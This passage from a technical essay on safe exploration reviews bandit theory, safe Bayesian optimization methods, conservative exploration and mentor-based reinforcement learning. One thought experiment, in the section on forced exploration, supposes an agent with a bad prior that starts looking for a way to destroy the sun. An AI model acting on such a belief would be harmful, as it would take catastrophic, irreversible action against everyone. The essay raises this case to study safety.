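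Economists call this incomplete learning. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who chooses between prices without knowing demand, and showed that even a seller who experiments optimally may settle permanently on the worse price. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, gave a simple proof for more general bandit problems. The survey *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) notes that the result depends on discounting, and that the optimal rule for the undiscounted problem does learn fully. The percentages above fit this pattern, since they shrink towards zero as the agent becomes more patient.

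Incomplete learning also depends on the agent having an option that teaches it nothing new. Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2008), in *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, studied options whose average rewards all depend on one unknown number. The agent learns about that number whichever option it plays, and the Bayes-optimal policy settles on the best option with probability 1. When they added one option with a known average, like the familiar machine above, the optimal agent could again settle on the wrong option.

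The retreat can be gradual. In *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, Loertscher and McLennan (2012) consider an agent that can vary its action continuously. For example, a seller might be unsure which of two demand curves is right, when both predict the same sales at a price of £10. As her beliefs approach the point where £10 looks best, she sets prices closer and closer to £10 and learns less and less from her sales. Loertscher and McLennan prove that her beliefs can converge to that point, leaving her still unsure which curve is right, even if she attaches some value to the future.

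None of these agents has made an error. If the new machine in the example is bad, the minimum for a uniformly good policy is ln *T* divided by KL(0.3, 0.7), or about 41 tries in a million rounds, which would lose only 8 units. If the machine is good, giving up on it early loses nearly 200,000. Someone who counted all million rounds equally would readily accept the smaller loss. But an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gives 99 per cent of the total weight to the next 44 rounds, so it has little reason to accept a loss now for a discovery that might come much later. The minimum follows from the requirement that an agent do well in every possible world in the long run. A Bayesian wants to do well on average, over a particular prior and horizon, and need not accept that requirement.

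### How much a wrong prior costs

Thompson sampling is a compromise between the two attitudes because it uses a prior but never quite stops exploring. It draws a world at random from the agent's beliefs and acts as if that world were the real one. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (2026) settles a 2014 conjecture by proving that, in bandit problems, this method chooses an inferior option at most twice as often on average as any other policy. However, the average is over the agent's prior, so the theorem gives no guarantee if that prior is wrong.

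In a short problem, a slightly wrong prior does limited harm. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues compared Thompson sampling under the true prior with Thompson sampling under a wrong one in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021). Let ε be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1, the wrong prior lowers expected total reward over *H* rounds by at most 2*H*²ε. One factor of *H* arises because each round adds at most 2ε to the chance that the two agents' histories differ. The other arises because an agent whose history differs can lose at most one unit of reward in each round.

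With ε = 0.001, the loss over 10 rounds is at most 0.2 units. Over 100 rounds the bound is 20 units, and beyond 500 rounds it exceeds the total reward available, so it guarantees nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that growth with *H*² is unavoidable in the worst case. But their worst case has far more options than rounds, so the agent has no time to try most of them. With few options and many rounds, the agent's own data can correct the prior.

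How long the correction takes depends on the weight *p* that the prior gives to the true world. In *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, Liu and Li (2015) found that, in a simple case, the worst-case regret is of order √(*T*/*p*) when *p* is small. Leaving out constant factors, the regret over 10,000 rounds is 1,000 units if *p* is 0.01, and 10,000 units, the most the agent could lose, if *p* is 0.0001. With a good prior the regret is of order √((1 − *p*)*T*), or 10 units if *p* is 0.99. Prior weights therefore don't affect the long-run minimum, but they can determine nearly all of the loss within any period a designer cares about. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) similarly notes that the standard guarantees for Thompson sampling assume a diffuse prior that leads the agent to try every option enough.

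A more efficient method might need much less exploration. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026) calculates the least exploration needed to overcome a prior that is confident in the wrong option. Its main application is choosing a drug dose. This minimum grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds. With five doses and a weight of 0.01 shared among the four that the prior disfavours, the log-odds against the right dose are about 6. Cutting the shared weight to 0.0001 raises them to 10.6. Thompson sampling can need more exploration than this minimum, partly because an agent that rarely samples the true world from its beliefs rarely runs the tests that would support it.

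Errors in the hypothesis class are more serious. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) studies an agent that starts with data from an earlier, similar problem and assumes that success rates have changed by no more than a stated margin. In one experiment, the true rates were again 0.6 and 0.5, and the agent had 500 earlier results for each option.

| Highest rate the agent allows for the better option | Regret |
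|---|---|
| 0.63 | Logarithmic |
| 0.54 | Logarithmic |
| 0.45 | Linear |

The second agent wrongly ruled out the true rate of 0.6, but it still believed the better option could beat 0.5, which was enough for it to perform well. It had less regret than a standard method without the earlier data, because those data helped it rule out the worse option. The third agent believed the better option couldn't reach 0.5 and played the worse one on almost every round. The harm was smaller when the earlier data came from an agent that had been trying to earn reward, because that agent had seldom played the option that looked bad and so left few misleading results about it.

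*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) classifies how Thompson sampling behaves with two options when none of its hypotheses is correct. Thompson sampling may still converge to the right choice. But when each option produces data that favour the hypothesis that it is the better one, the option the agent ends up with depends on early luck. When each option produces data against that hypothesis, the agent switches between them forever.

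### When no deliberate exploration is needed

A greedy agent always takes the option that looks best on its data so far. If it tries machines A and B once each, there is a 20 per cent chance that A fails and B succeeds. A's average is then 0 and B's will always be above 0, so the agent never plays A again.

In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out exactly when this can happen for any finite list of possible worlds. They call a possible world a decoy if its best option is inferior in the true world but has the same average reward in both. An agent that believes in the decoy plays that option, gets the reward it expected and has no reason to change. Armstrong's Hell is a decoy for an agent in Heaven, since outputting 0 earns the same small reward in both. If the list contains a decoy for the true world, a greedy agent that starts by trying each option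 once has some chance of staying with the wrong option forever. Otherwise, its regret grows only logarithmically.

The case where the two rates add to 1.1 has no decoys, because an agent that plays B long enough to learn that it pays 0.5 can work out that A pays 0.6. Slivkins and colleagues say that greedy choice succeeds only where the problem is so easy that any reasonable method would. In most of the standard structures they examined, greedy choice can fail for almost all sets of rewards, though the chance of failure may be very small. It does better when circumstances vary. For instance, a website with many kinds of visitor may end up trying all its options because different ones look best for different people.

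### Beyond slot machines

Similar results hold in richer environments, as long as the agent can always get back to where it was. The standard model is a Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the action. Leike cites a 2009 result by Peter Auer and colleagues for processes in which the agent can reach every state from every other. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, their algorithm's regret after *t* steps is at most

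*dS*√(*At*),

where *S* is the number of states, *A* is the number of actions and *d*, the diameter, is the number of steps needed on average to get from one state to another in the worst case. No prior appears here either. With 20 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 10, the formula gives 4 million units over 100 million steps, or 4 per cent of the maximum reward. With a diameter of 1,000, it gives 400 million, which is more than the agent could possibly lose. The guarantee gets weaker as mistakes take longer to undo, and a trap makes the diameter infinite.

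Leike proves a more general result, that an agent's average regret in a recoverable environment tends to zero if its expected shortfall does. The agent's discounting must meet certain conditions, one of which is that its effective horizon grows more slowly than its age. Thompson sampling's average regret therefore tends to zero in any recoverable environment in its hypothesis class, whatever the prior weights.

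Even the Bayes-optimal agent can do without a forced minimum of exploration in some of these settings. Leike and Hutter noted that their result on dogmatic priors does not cover classes of environments in which some policy could learn to act optimally from any history, however bad. In such a class, an agent whose effective horizon grows without limit comes to act optimally under any prior weights, much as the undiscounted bandit player does. But every environment in the agent's hypothesis class must be free of traps, not just the real one. If the class also includes environments with traps, a dogmatic prior can keep the agent on one slot machine for life in a casino where every machine is harmless. A forced schedule would make it try the others, but the designer would have to know that the casino was harmless before imposing one.

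### When one try can be fatal

An agent can tolerate the tries that the Lai and Robbins bound requires because each try of an inferior option loses only the gap in average reward. If each try of machine B also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanently wrecking both machines, the 450 tries over 10,000 rounds would carry a 36 per cent risk of disaster. That risk would approach certainty as the required number of tries grew.

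The theorem remains true in such cases, but it applies only to uniformly good policies, those that do well in every world. When an untried action may be fatal, there may be no such policy. For example, when the agent must choose between two unlabelled actions, every policy has linear regret in at least one world, so none is uniformly good and the theorem's minimum is of no use to the designer.

In Armstrong's Heaven and Hell, the KL divergence between the two possible results of outputting 1 is infinite, so the formula puts the required rate of exploration at zero. A bandit player would lose almost nothing by exploring, because a single try is enough to tell the two apart, but in Hell that try is fatal. The same problem can arise with drug doses. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* gives the example of a patient who lacks DPD, an enzyme that breaks down certain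 chemotherapy drugs. A model fitted to the general population is badly wrong for this patient. A standard dose can be lethal, and a doctor who doesn't know about the deficiency can't rely on later doses to correct the first.

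## How much prior knowledge do practical safe-exploration methods need?

A doctor who knows nothing about a patient's enzymes can still hope to avoid a lethal dose by starting with a small one and raising it in steps. This works only if small increases in dose cause small increases in effect, which the doctor has to assume before the first increase. Similarly, engineers who tune robots and industrial controllers have developed several methods for exploring without breaking the machine, and each requires some prior knowledge.

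### A safe set that grows

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is the best known of these methods. Suppose an engineer is tuning one parameter of a drone's controller. Each setting has a true performance score, which she can measure only with noise, and a setting that scores below zero may crash the drone. She wants to find the best setting without ever trying one that scores below zero.

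She first has to supply at least one setting that she knows is safe, typically the one already in use. SafeOpt then models the scores with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole curves. The model includes a kernel, a formula for how strongly the scores at two settings should be correlated. The usual kernel equals 1 for identical settings and falls towards 0 as the settings get further apart. After each measurement, the model gives every setting a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near the settings she has tried. SafeOpt uses these to calculate an interval from μ − βσ to μ + βσ, where a larger multiplier β makes the interval wider.

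The engineer also supplies *L*, an upper limit on how steeply the score can change. Suppose *L* is 2 per unit of the dial, and she measures at the safe setting 1.2, where the model gives a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With β = 3, the interval starts at 0.5, so every setting within 0.25 units must score at least zero, and SafeOpt extends its safe set to 1.45. With β = 6, the interval starts at 0.2 and the safe set extends only to 1.3. With β = 10, the interval starts at −0.2, so the measurement adds no settings to the safe set.

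Within the safe set, SafeOpt looks for settings that might be the best and settings that might enlarge the set. It tries the one with the widest interval, updates the model and repeats. As Fiedler, Menn and colleagues explain in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), SafeOpt converges with high probability to the best setting it can reach safely, provided the engineer has set it up correctly. If unsafe settings separate the current setting from a better one, SafeOpt never reaches the better one. It therefore pursues requirement (b), which limits the danger, but does not meet requirement (a) for settings beyond the unsafe ones.

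The guarantee also depends on β being large enough to keep the true curve inside the intervals at every setting and every step. The formula for β adds a term for measurement noise to a number *B*, which must be at least as large as the curve's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. Such a space contains the curves that one can make by adding together bumps shaped like the kernel. The norm is large if a curve is tall or changes sharply between settings that the kernel treats as similar. If the kernel gives two settings a value of *k*, their scores can differ by at most

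*B*√(2(1 − *k*)).

For *k* = 0.99, that is 0.35 if *B* is 2.5 and 1.41 if *B* is 10. A limit on the norm therefore limits how rough the curve can be.

Together, *B* and the kernel define a set of possible curves. SafeOpt's guarantee holds for each curve in the set, however unlikely anyone thinks that curve is, because only the measurement noise is random. The guarantee therefore needs a hypothesis class but no prior weights, much like the bandit bounds for structured problems.

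### A limit that nobody knows how to set

Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of had replaced the formula for β with a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. This made the method usable but removed the guarantee. To measure the effect, they generated 100 random curves with a norm of exactly 10 and chose a threshold for each so that some settings were safe and others weren't. They ran each version of the method 10,000 times on every curve, with 20 trials per run. For versions that used the formula for β, they set it to allow a 1 per cent chance of an unsafe trial.

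| Version | Runs that never got started | Runs with an unsafe trial | The same, on the worst curve | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2, the rule of thumb | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| *B* = 2.5, too low | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| *B* = 10, correct | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| *B* = 20, too high | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

Final performance is the score of the setting the method considered best, as a share of the distance from the safety threshold to the highest possible score. Fiedler and colleagues made the task somewhat easier for all the versions by always placing the starting point on the same safe stretch as the best setting, so no run had to cross an unsafe gap to reach it.

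With *B* at twice its true value, about two thirds of the runs got stuck at the start. Three in ten got stuck even with the correct value. With the low value of 2.5, fewer than 1 per cent of the runs overall included an unsafe trial, but on the worst curve 13.4 per cent did. The overall figure might satisfy someone whose prior matched the way Fiedler and colleagues generated the curves, but an engineer has only one drone and doesn't know which curve it has.

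She also has no good way to choose *B*. Mathematicians understand the RKHS norm well, but Fiedler and colleagues knew of no way to get a number for it from what engineers usually know about their machines. She can't find it by trial and error, because the safety requirement applies from the first trial, and she can't just pick a very cautious value, because it isn't clear what would count as cautious. The kernel has to be right as well. When Fiedler and colleagues gave the model a length scale four times too long, so that it treated distant settings as similar, SafeOpt made unsafe trials even with the correct norm.

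Their alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization or LoSBO, doesn't use the Gaussian process to decide what is safe. It needs the slope limit *L*, which SafeOpt already required, and a limit *E* on the size of the measurement error. If a measurement at some setting gives *y*, a setting at distance *d* is safe whenever

*y* − *E* − *Ld*

is at or above the threshold. With a reading of 1.0, an error of at most 0.1, a slope of at most 3 and a threshold of 0, everything within 0.3 units is safe. This follows by simple subtraction, so if *L* and *E* are right, LoSBO never makes an unsafe trial. The Gaussian process still suggests which safe setting to try next, but a bad model can now only waste trials.

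LoSBO's results in the table depend on a slope limit that a real user wouldn't have. Fiedler and colleagues calculated the steepest slope of each true curve and added 10 per cent. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests that engineers could derive a limit from physics or a detailed simulation, but leaves the user to judge whether it is reliable in a particular case. Engineers can't estimate the limit from experiments on the machine, because those experiments would already have to be safe. A review from September 2026, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, still describes finding such a limit as "not trivial". LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of eventually finding the best reachable setting, and its designers suspect that it fails to explore properly in some unusual cases.

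### Estimating the limit from data

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) keeps SafeOpt's approach but tries to estimate *B* from the data. It generates many random curves that pass close to the measurements so far, calculates the norm of each one, which is easy for an artificial curve, and sets *B* to the average norm plus a safety margin. This works only if the real curve's norm is no higher than the average norm of such random curves.

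*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version, which ranks the norms of 1,000 random curves and takes a value from high up the ranking. Instead of the assumption about averages, it assumes that the real curve's norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the random curves' norms. At the settings used in the experiments, the theory then guarantees, with 99 per cent confidence, that a run will be safe with a probability of at least 89 per cent. SafeOpt can guarantee a probability of 99 per cent, but only if the user already knows *B*.

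The method did better in tests than its theory guarantees. On 200 artificial curves, it underestimated the norm only twice. On a curve with a norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe trials when *B* was 1 and failed to find the best setting in the time allowed when *B* was 25. The new method found the best setting without any unsafe trials. Tokmak and colleagues also trained policies for six simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft. They then changed the conditions, for example by adding wind, and the method adjusted all six policies without an unsafe trial. It also safely improved the balancing controller of a real pendulum over 30 experiments.

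The 200 artificial curves were randomly generated in much the same way as the curves the method uses to estimate the norm, so they test the mathematics better than the assumption. The pendulum is better evidence for the assumption, though it is only one machine. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that generating random curves "impose[s] a prior on *f*", the unknown function, and essentially makes the method Bayesian. They argue that assuming a value for *B* in advance also imposes prior knowledge, while their estimate at least changes as data come in.

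Data from the safe region give only limited information about the rest. Tokmak and colleagues expect sharp changes in unsafe regions. In their example, a controller multiplies a machine's deviation from balance by a fixed number at each step. After 100,000 steps, the deviation has almost disappeared if the number is 0.9999, but has grown about 22,000-fold if it is 1.0001. The scores can thus be smooth at every setting the method has tried and drop sharply just beyond them. To limit *B*, the method has to assume that the real curve doesn't do this more often than the random ones do. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) makes the more general point that without an assumption such as a known limit on the norm, one can't estimate how wrong a model might be in the worst case.

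Newer methods change other parts of the procedure but still rely on prior knowledge. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) assumes a known norm, and *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) requires at least one setting the user knows is safe.

A method can avoid any smoothness assumption if it accepts some unsafe trials. In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) let the user choose what share of trials may be unsafe, say 10 per cent. The method keeps a running tally of how far it is above or below that target. After an unsafe trial it widens its intervals, and if the tally gets too high it returns to the settings the user listed as safe until the tally has fallen. With exact measurements, the share of unsafe trials stays within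 the target whatever the true curve. With noisy measurements, this guarantee also requires a limit on how often the noise gives a misleading result.

This guarantee needs no prior, but a 10 per cent target permits 20 unsafe trials out of 200. That may be fine for a drone with cheap rotors. If a single unsafe trial is fatal, the target must be zero, and the method can then never try settings beyond those it was given unless it makes assumptions about the curve.

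### The same risk limit under three priors

The methods described so far choose settings for a machine. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) instead studies an agent that moves around. It tests the agent under three different priors, which gives unusually direct evidence of how much the prior matters.

The agent has to cross a narrow bridge on a 20-by-20 grid. It can move in four directions or stay still, and it slips in a random direction 4 per cent of the time. It can see which squares within two steps are unsafe but has to learn how its own movements work. One part of the agent learns to earn reward, and a second part estimates the chance that an action will lead to an unsafe square within the next two steps. The second part blocks an action unless it is confident enough that this chance is below a set limit. If every action is blocked,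 the agent takes the one that seems least risky.

The agent's beliefs are stored as counts of the results of each action. The uninformative prior gives each of the five possible results a count of one, so the agent starts out believing that an intended move has a 20 per cent chance of working. The weak prior raises the count for the intended result to 12, which makes the chance 75 per cent. The accurate prior raises it to 96, which gives the true chance of 96 per cent. Mitta and colleagues ran ten agents under each combination of prior and risk limit and averaged the results.

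| Prior | Risk limit | Crossings | Unsafe entries | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 33% | 404.3 | 54.2 | 500 |
| Uninformative | 1% | 506.0 | 417.9 | 1,500 |
| Weak | 33% | 424.3 | 32.1 | 500 |
| Weak | 1% | 384.6 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Accurate | 1% | 407.4 | 14.4 | 500 |
| Accurate | 0.33% | 421.3 | 1.1 | 500 |

A standard learning algorithm with no such safeguard entered unsafe squares about 990 times in 1,500 episodes.

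With the uninformative prior, tightening the risk limit from 33 per cent to 1 per cent made the agent less safe. The agent also made fewer than 30 crossings in the first 500 episodes, so Mitta and colleagues ran it for another thousand. The first time this agent comes near an unsafe square, every action seems to carry far more than a 1 per cent risk, so it picks one at random. If it picks "stay" and nothing bad happens, its estimate of the chance that "stay" moves it into a neighbouring unsafe square falls from one in five to one in six. Its estimates for the other actions remain at one in five, so "stay" now looks safest. The agent then chooses "stay" on every later visit and never learns about the other actions. In one run, it kept choosing "stay" on a single square until it slipped off.

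At the same 1 per cent limit, the agent with the accurate prior was less safe than the one with the weak prior. The first agent correctly put the chance of slipping in any one wrong direction at 1 per cent, so it walked right beside unsafe squares and sometimes slipped into them. The second put that chance at 6.25 per cent and kept one square further away, so its error acted as an unintended safety margin. When Mitta and colleagues gave the accurate agent a stricter limit of 0.33 per cent, it entered unsafe squares about once per 500 episodes and learned faster than any other version.

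The margin wasn't reliable either. When Mitta and colleagues also allowed diagonal moves, the agent with the weak prior and the 1 per cent limit made only 17.6 crossings in 500 episodes and entered unsafe squares 14.5 times. Raising the limit to 33 per cent increased crossings to 444.7 and unsafe entries to 38.9.

A designer can't tell how much actual risk a limit of 1 per cent allows without knowing what the agent believes, because the limit applies to the agent's own estimate of the risk. In the version without diagonal moves, this limit led to unsafe entries in about one episode in a thousand, one in 35 or more than one in four, depending on the prior.

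Mitta and colleagues accept that any guarantee of safety may leave parts of the environment unexplored, because the agent has to avoid what it believes is too dangerous. Their agents could also recover from entering an unsafe square, which they could not do in a real trap. Only the episode ended, and the agent started the next one with what it had learned. In a second test, based on the game *Pacman*, an agent with the uninformative prior and a 33 per cent limit was caught by the ghost 77 times before its overall success rate passed 75 per cent.

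### Starting from a policy that is already safe

A designer can give the agent a cautious policy instead of a description of the environment. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that uses one. This "policy prior" is a way of behaving, not a set of probabilities. It could come from a simulator or from records of past behaviour, and it may perform poorly as long as it is safe.

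The designer sets a budget for the total cost of an episode, where cost measures harm such as hitting obstacles. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes that action and then follows the cautious policy. Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 4. If the estimate for the proposed action is 5, the total is 9 and the agent takes the action. If uncertainty in the model raises the estimate to 7, the total is 11 and the cautious policy takes over.

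The agent plans in a learned model of the environment, where mistakes do no harm. To encourage exploration, it gets extra reward there for heading towards parts of the environment where the model's predictions are uncertain. A simulated run ends whenever the cautious policy would have had to take over, and the agent receives, as its final reward, a low estimate of what that policy would go on to earn. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the takeover when it can safely earn more. As real data reduce the model's uncertainty, the estimates become less pessimistic and the agent can go to places that the cautious policy would have avoided.

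Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, and that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proof requires the following:

- The random disturbances follow a normal distribution.
- The designer knows limits on how sharply the environment's behaviour, the rewards and the costs can change.
- The designer knows a limit on the RKHS norm of the environment's behaviour.
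- The cautious policy is safe in every environment that the initial model considers possible, and from every state its expected future cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy.

So SOOPER needs the safe policy in addition to SafeOpt's smoothness limits. The last condition is also a strong one, because SOOPER may switch to the safe policy in the middle of whatever the exploring agent was doing. For example, a driver who has always stayed on the road by driving slowly hasn't shown that she can take over a car that is already skidding.

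SOOPER stayed within its safety limits on all five simulated tasks in which the environment differed from the one used to train the cautious policy. Competing methods that also stayed within the limits earned no more reward, and often less. SOOPER also worked from camera images and from a policy trained only on recorded data. The most convincing test used a real remote-controlled car that had to steer around three tyres to reach a goal. In five repetitions, the car stayed within its limits throughout learning and eventually earned about twice as much reward as the cautious policy.

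These successes don't confirm the theorem's assumptions, because the working version measured uncertainty by the disagreement among a group of neural networks. It didn't require anyone to supply the RKHS norm, and its uncertainty estimates weren't guaranteed to be wide enough, though Wendl and colleagues found them reliable in practice. The guarantee also concerns the expected total cost of an episode, after which the agent starts again. An agent that might meet a trap needs to learn in a single run with no resets and needs a guarantee that it will avoid particular states, but Wendl and colleagues leave both cases for future work.

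### A budget for losses

A known safe policy can also serve simply as a standard of comparison. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to try new strategies while keeping its revenue above a fixed baseline at all times. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) writes the constraint as

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *rₜ* ≥ (1 − α)*tr*ᵦ for every *t*,

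where *r*ᵦ is the reward from the usual strategy and α is the fraction of it that the company is prepared to lose. At each step, an ordinary bandit algorithm proposes an option. The company tries it if the total so far is high enough to absorb a bad result, and otherwise uses the baseline.

Suppose the usual strategy earns £100 a day and α is 0.1. The company must then have earned at least £90 for each day that has passed. Nine ordinary days bring in £900, the minimum required for ten days, so the company can spend the tenth on something that might earn nothing. It can repeat this forever, so it can explore on one day in ten even if every experiment fails. A uniformly good bandit method needs far fewer tries, because the number it needs grows only logarithmically with time. If an experiment finds a strategy that earns £120 a day, the extra income pays for more experiments.

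The company chooses α according to how much it can afford to lose. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) assumes that the company also knows what its usual strategy earns, which is reasonable for a business with years of records, and later drops that assumption. Nobody has to specify how likely a new strategy is to be good. Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that, when rewards follow fixed probabilities, their algorithm gives up close to the minimum reward necessary to stay above the baseline. Of all the practical methods, this approach is the closest to the exploration rate Armstrong hoped for.

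The rule works because a bad day costs at most £100 and is over by the next morning. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) gives the example of a recommendation service that limits exploration to avoid losing too many customers through bad suggestions. If one experiment would instead bankrupt the company for good, the rule would still allow it after 1,000 ordinary days, because the company would have earned £100,000 and one day without revenue would be well within its budget. The ruined company would continue to satisfy the constraint until day 1,111.

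*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* explains that milder problems arise as soon as actions have lasting effects. An agent that returns to its baseline policy may not earn the baseline reward right away, because exploration has left it in a different state. It therefore can't rely on the baseline to rebuild its budget.

### Is this easier to supply than a prior?

A designer could reply that even the more demanding of these methods require much less than a full prior. LoSBO needs only one safe setting and two numbers, *L* and *E*. The safe setting may be the one a factory has used for years. The numbers may follow from a motor's maximum power or a sensor's data sheet, and other engineers can check them. The designer also knows which way to err, because raising *L* or *E* can only make LoSBO more cautious. Adjusting a prior has no consistently cautious direction. In Dai's example,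 putting more weight on the theory that the experiment destroys the universe discourages the agent from running it, but putting more weight on the theory that the universe ends *without* the experiment encourages it.

This reply is largely right for a machine with adjustable settings and a record of safe operation. But specialists used SafeOpt for years with a constant in place of the limit that made it safe. Too much caution can also keep a run from getting started, as some runs showed. And a slope limit is more rigid than a prior. A Bayesian who thinks a steep curve is unlikely can change her mind, but LoSBO with *L* = 2 treats any slope steeper than 2 as impossible. For a patient who lacks the DPD enzyme, raising the dose in small steps would be safe only if the steps were small enough for that patient's steeper curve.

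Smoothness also helps only when there are intermediate actions between the familiar action and the new one. Armstrong's agent has just two actions. Suppose they are one unit apart, so that a slope limit caps the difference between their rewards. Outputting 0 earns 0.01, and outputting 1 earns 1 in Heaven and nothing in Hell. A limit below 0.01 would rule out Hell and certify the new action as safe, but it would also rule out Heaven, leaving no reason to try the action. A limit of 0.99 or more allows both Heaven and Hell, so the agent outputs 0 forever. A fallback policy doesn't help either. "Always output 0" is safe until the agent outputs 1, but in Hell it earns nothing afterwards, so SOOPER would not try outputting 1 unless the designer had already excluded Hell from its initial model.

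## Can a mentor take the place of a good prior?

A person who already knows whether Armstrong's agent is in Heaven or Hell could show it, which no slope limit or fallback policy can do. In the 2015 discussion on LessWrong, one commenter wanted to make this a regular stage of development. The commenter argued that there is no single correct prior, so designers should start with a "pure learning" phase, in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and makes it produce various outputs. After a long enough phase, agents with different universal priors should reach much the same beliefs, though the commenter conceded that a ridiculous prior would take extremely long to correct.

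### A test that nobody should run

Dai asked how the operator would know when the agent had explored enough. For example, the agent's prior might give a large weight to a world exactly like ours, except that many good things happen if the sun blows up.

Suppose the agent currently earns 0.5 per step. It assigns 60 per cent probability to a world where destroying the sun brings a reward of 1 per step forever, and 40 per cent to the ordinary world, where it brings nothing. Everything the operator is willing to try has the same result in both worlds, so the odds are still 60 to 40 after a million forced steps. When the forced phase ends, the agent expects 0.6 per step from destroying the sun, which is more than the 0.5 it earns now, so it starts looking for a way to do it. An operator in Heaven could correct the agent's belief in Hell with one harmless demonstration, but here the operator would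 have to destroy the sun to correct the agent's belief.

Dai concluded that forced exploration isn't enough for an agent with a bad prior. It would help with "semi-good" priors, which a certain amount of forced exploration reliably turns into good ones, but Dai knew of no proposal for such a prior. The commenter replied that an agent would need a learning phase even if its designer had the formula for the right prior, because an agent with limited computing power would at first use only a rough approximation. The commenter may be right, but the operator still wouldn't know which dangerous beliefs were untested when the phase ended.

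In later proposals, a mentor is available throughout the agent's lifetime. The agent must decide when to ask for help and what to conclude from the mentor's choices.

### Learning from what the mentor avoids

In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can either act at each step or delegate to a mentor, whom Kosoy calls an advisor. When it delegates, the mentor acts in its place, and the agent sees both the action and its result. The mentor must be "ε-sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and that, in every state, it has a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

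A sane mentor doesn't have to be skilful. When the task is to choose among slot machines, where no choice does lasting harm, a mentor who picks at random is sane for a small enough ε. An agent that always delegated to this mentor would keep losing reward. An earlier version of the idea, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, required a mentor whose most likely choice was the best one. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* relaxed this requirement for settings where the agent can see its rewards.

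Kosoy's agent starts with a list of *N* equally likely hypotheses, each describing an environment and the mentor's behaviour in it. At regular intervals, the agent draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs, as in Thompson sampling, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks the other hypotheses on its list and delegates to the mentor if any of them implies that the mentor would never take that action in the current state. It also deletes hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold η, so it can act despite a small chance that the action is unsafe.

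Delegating to a mentor solves the problem of two unlabelled actions, where an agent without help must do badly in one environment or the other. Suppose action *a* is safe in the first environment and fatal in the second, and action *b* is the reverse. A sane mentor always takes *a* in the first environment and *b* in the second. If the agent is in the first environment and plans to take *a*, it delegates, because a mentor in the second environment would never take *a*. The mentor then takes *a*, which rules out the second environment, so the agent learns that *b* is fatal without anyone having tried it.

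The agent can draw this conclusion because its hypotheses link the mentor's behaviour to the location of the trap. Kosoy says that nobody can overcome the problem of traps without prior knowledge. People already have that knowledge for any task they can do, and the difficulty is getting it into the agent. Kosoy finds putting a person in the loop attractive because much human knowledge is intuitive and hard to formalize.

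The guarantee concerns agents that look far ahead. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the bound on the share of reward lost shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the bound on delegations grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If γ rises from 0.9999 to 0.99999999, the agent looks 10,000 times as far ahead, but the bound on delegations is only ten times as high. But the bound on lost reward also contains a factor of *N*^1.5, which is 1,000 for a list of 100 hypotheses. Even ignoring its other constants, the bound guarantees nothing for such a list until 1 − γ is below 10⁻¹², which means planning over more than a trillion steps.

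The agent may also delete the true hypothesis, after which nothing reliably keeps it out of traps. Averaged over the list, the chance of this is at most η(*N* − 1), or about 0.1 per cent with 100 hypotheses and a threshold of 0.00001. With a threshold that low, the expected number of delegations is large, of the order of ln *N*/(ηε), or 4.6 million if ε is 0.1. Giving every hypothesis the same weight at the start helps protect the true one, because an agent whose prior gave it a weight below η could delete it after a single step.

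### Deferring when there is something to learn

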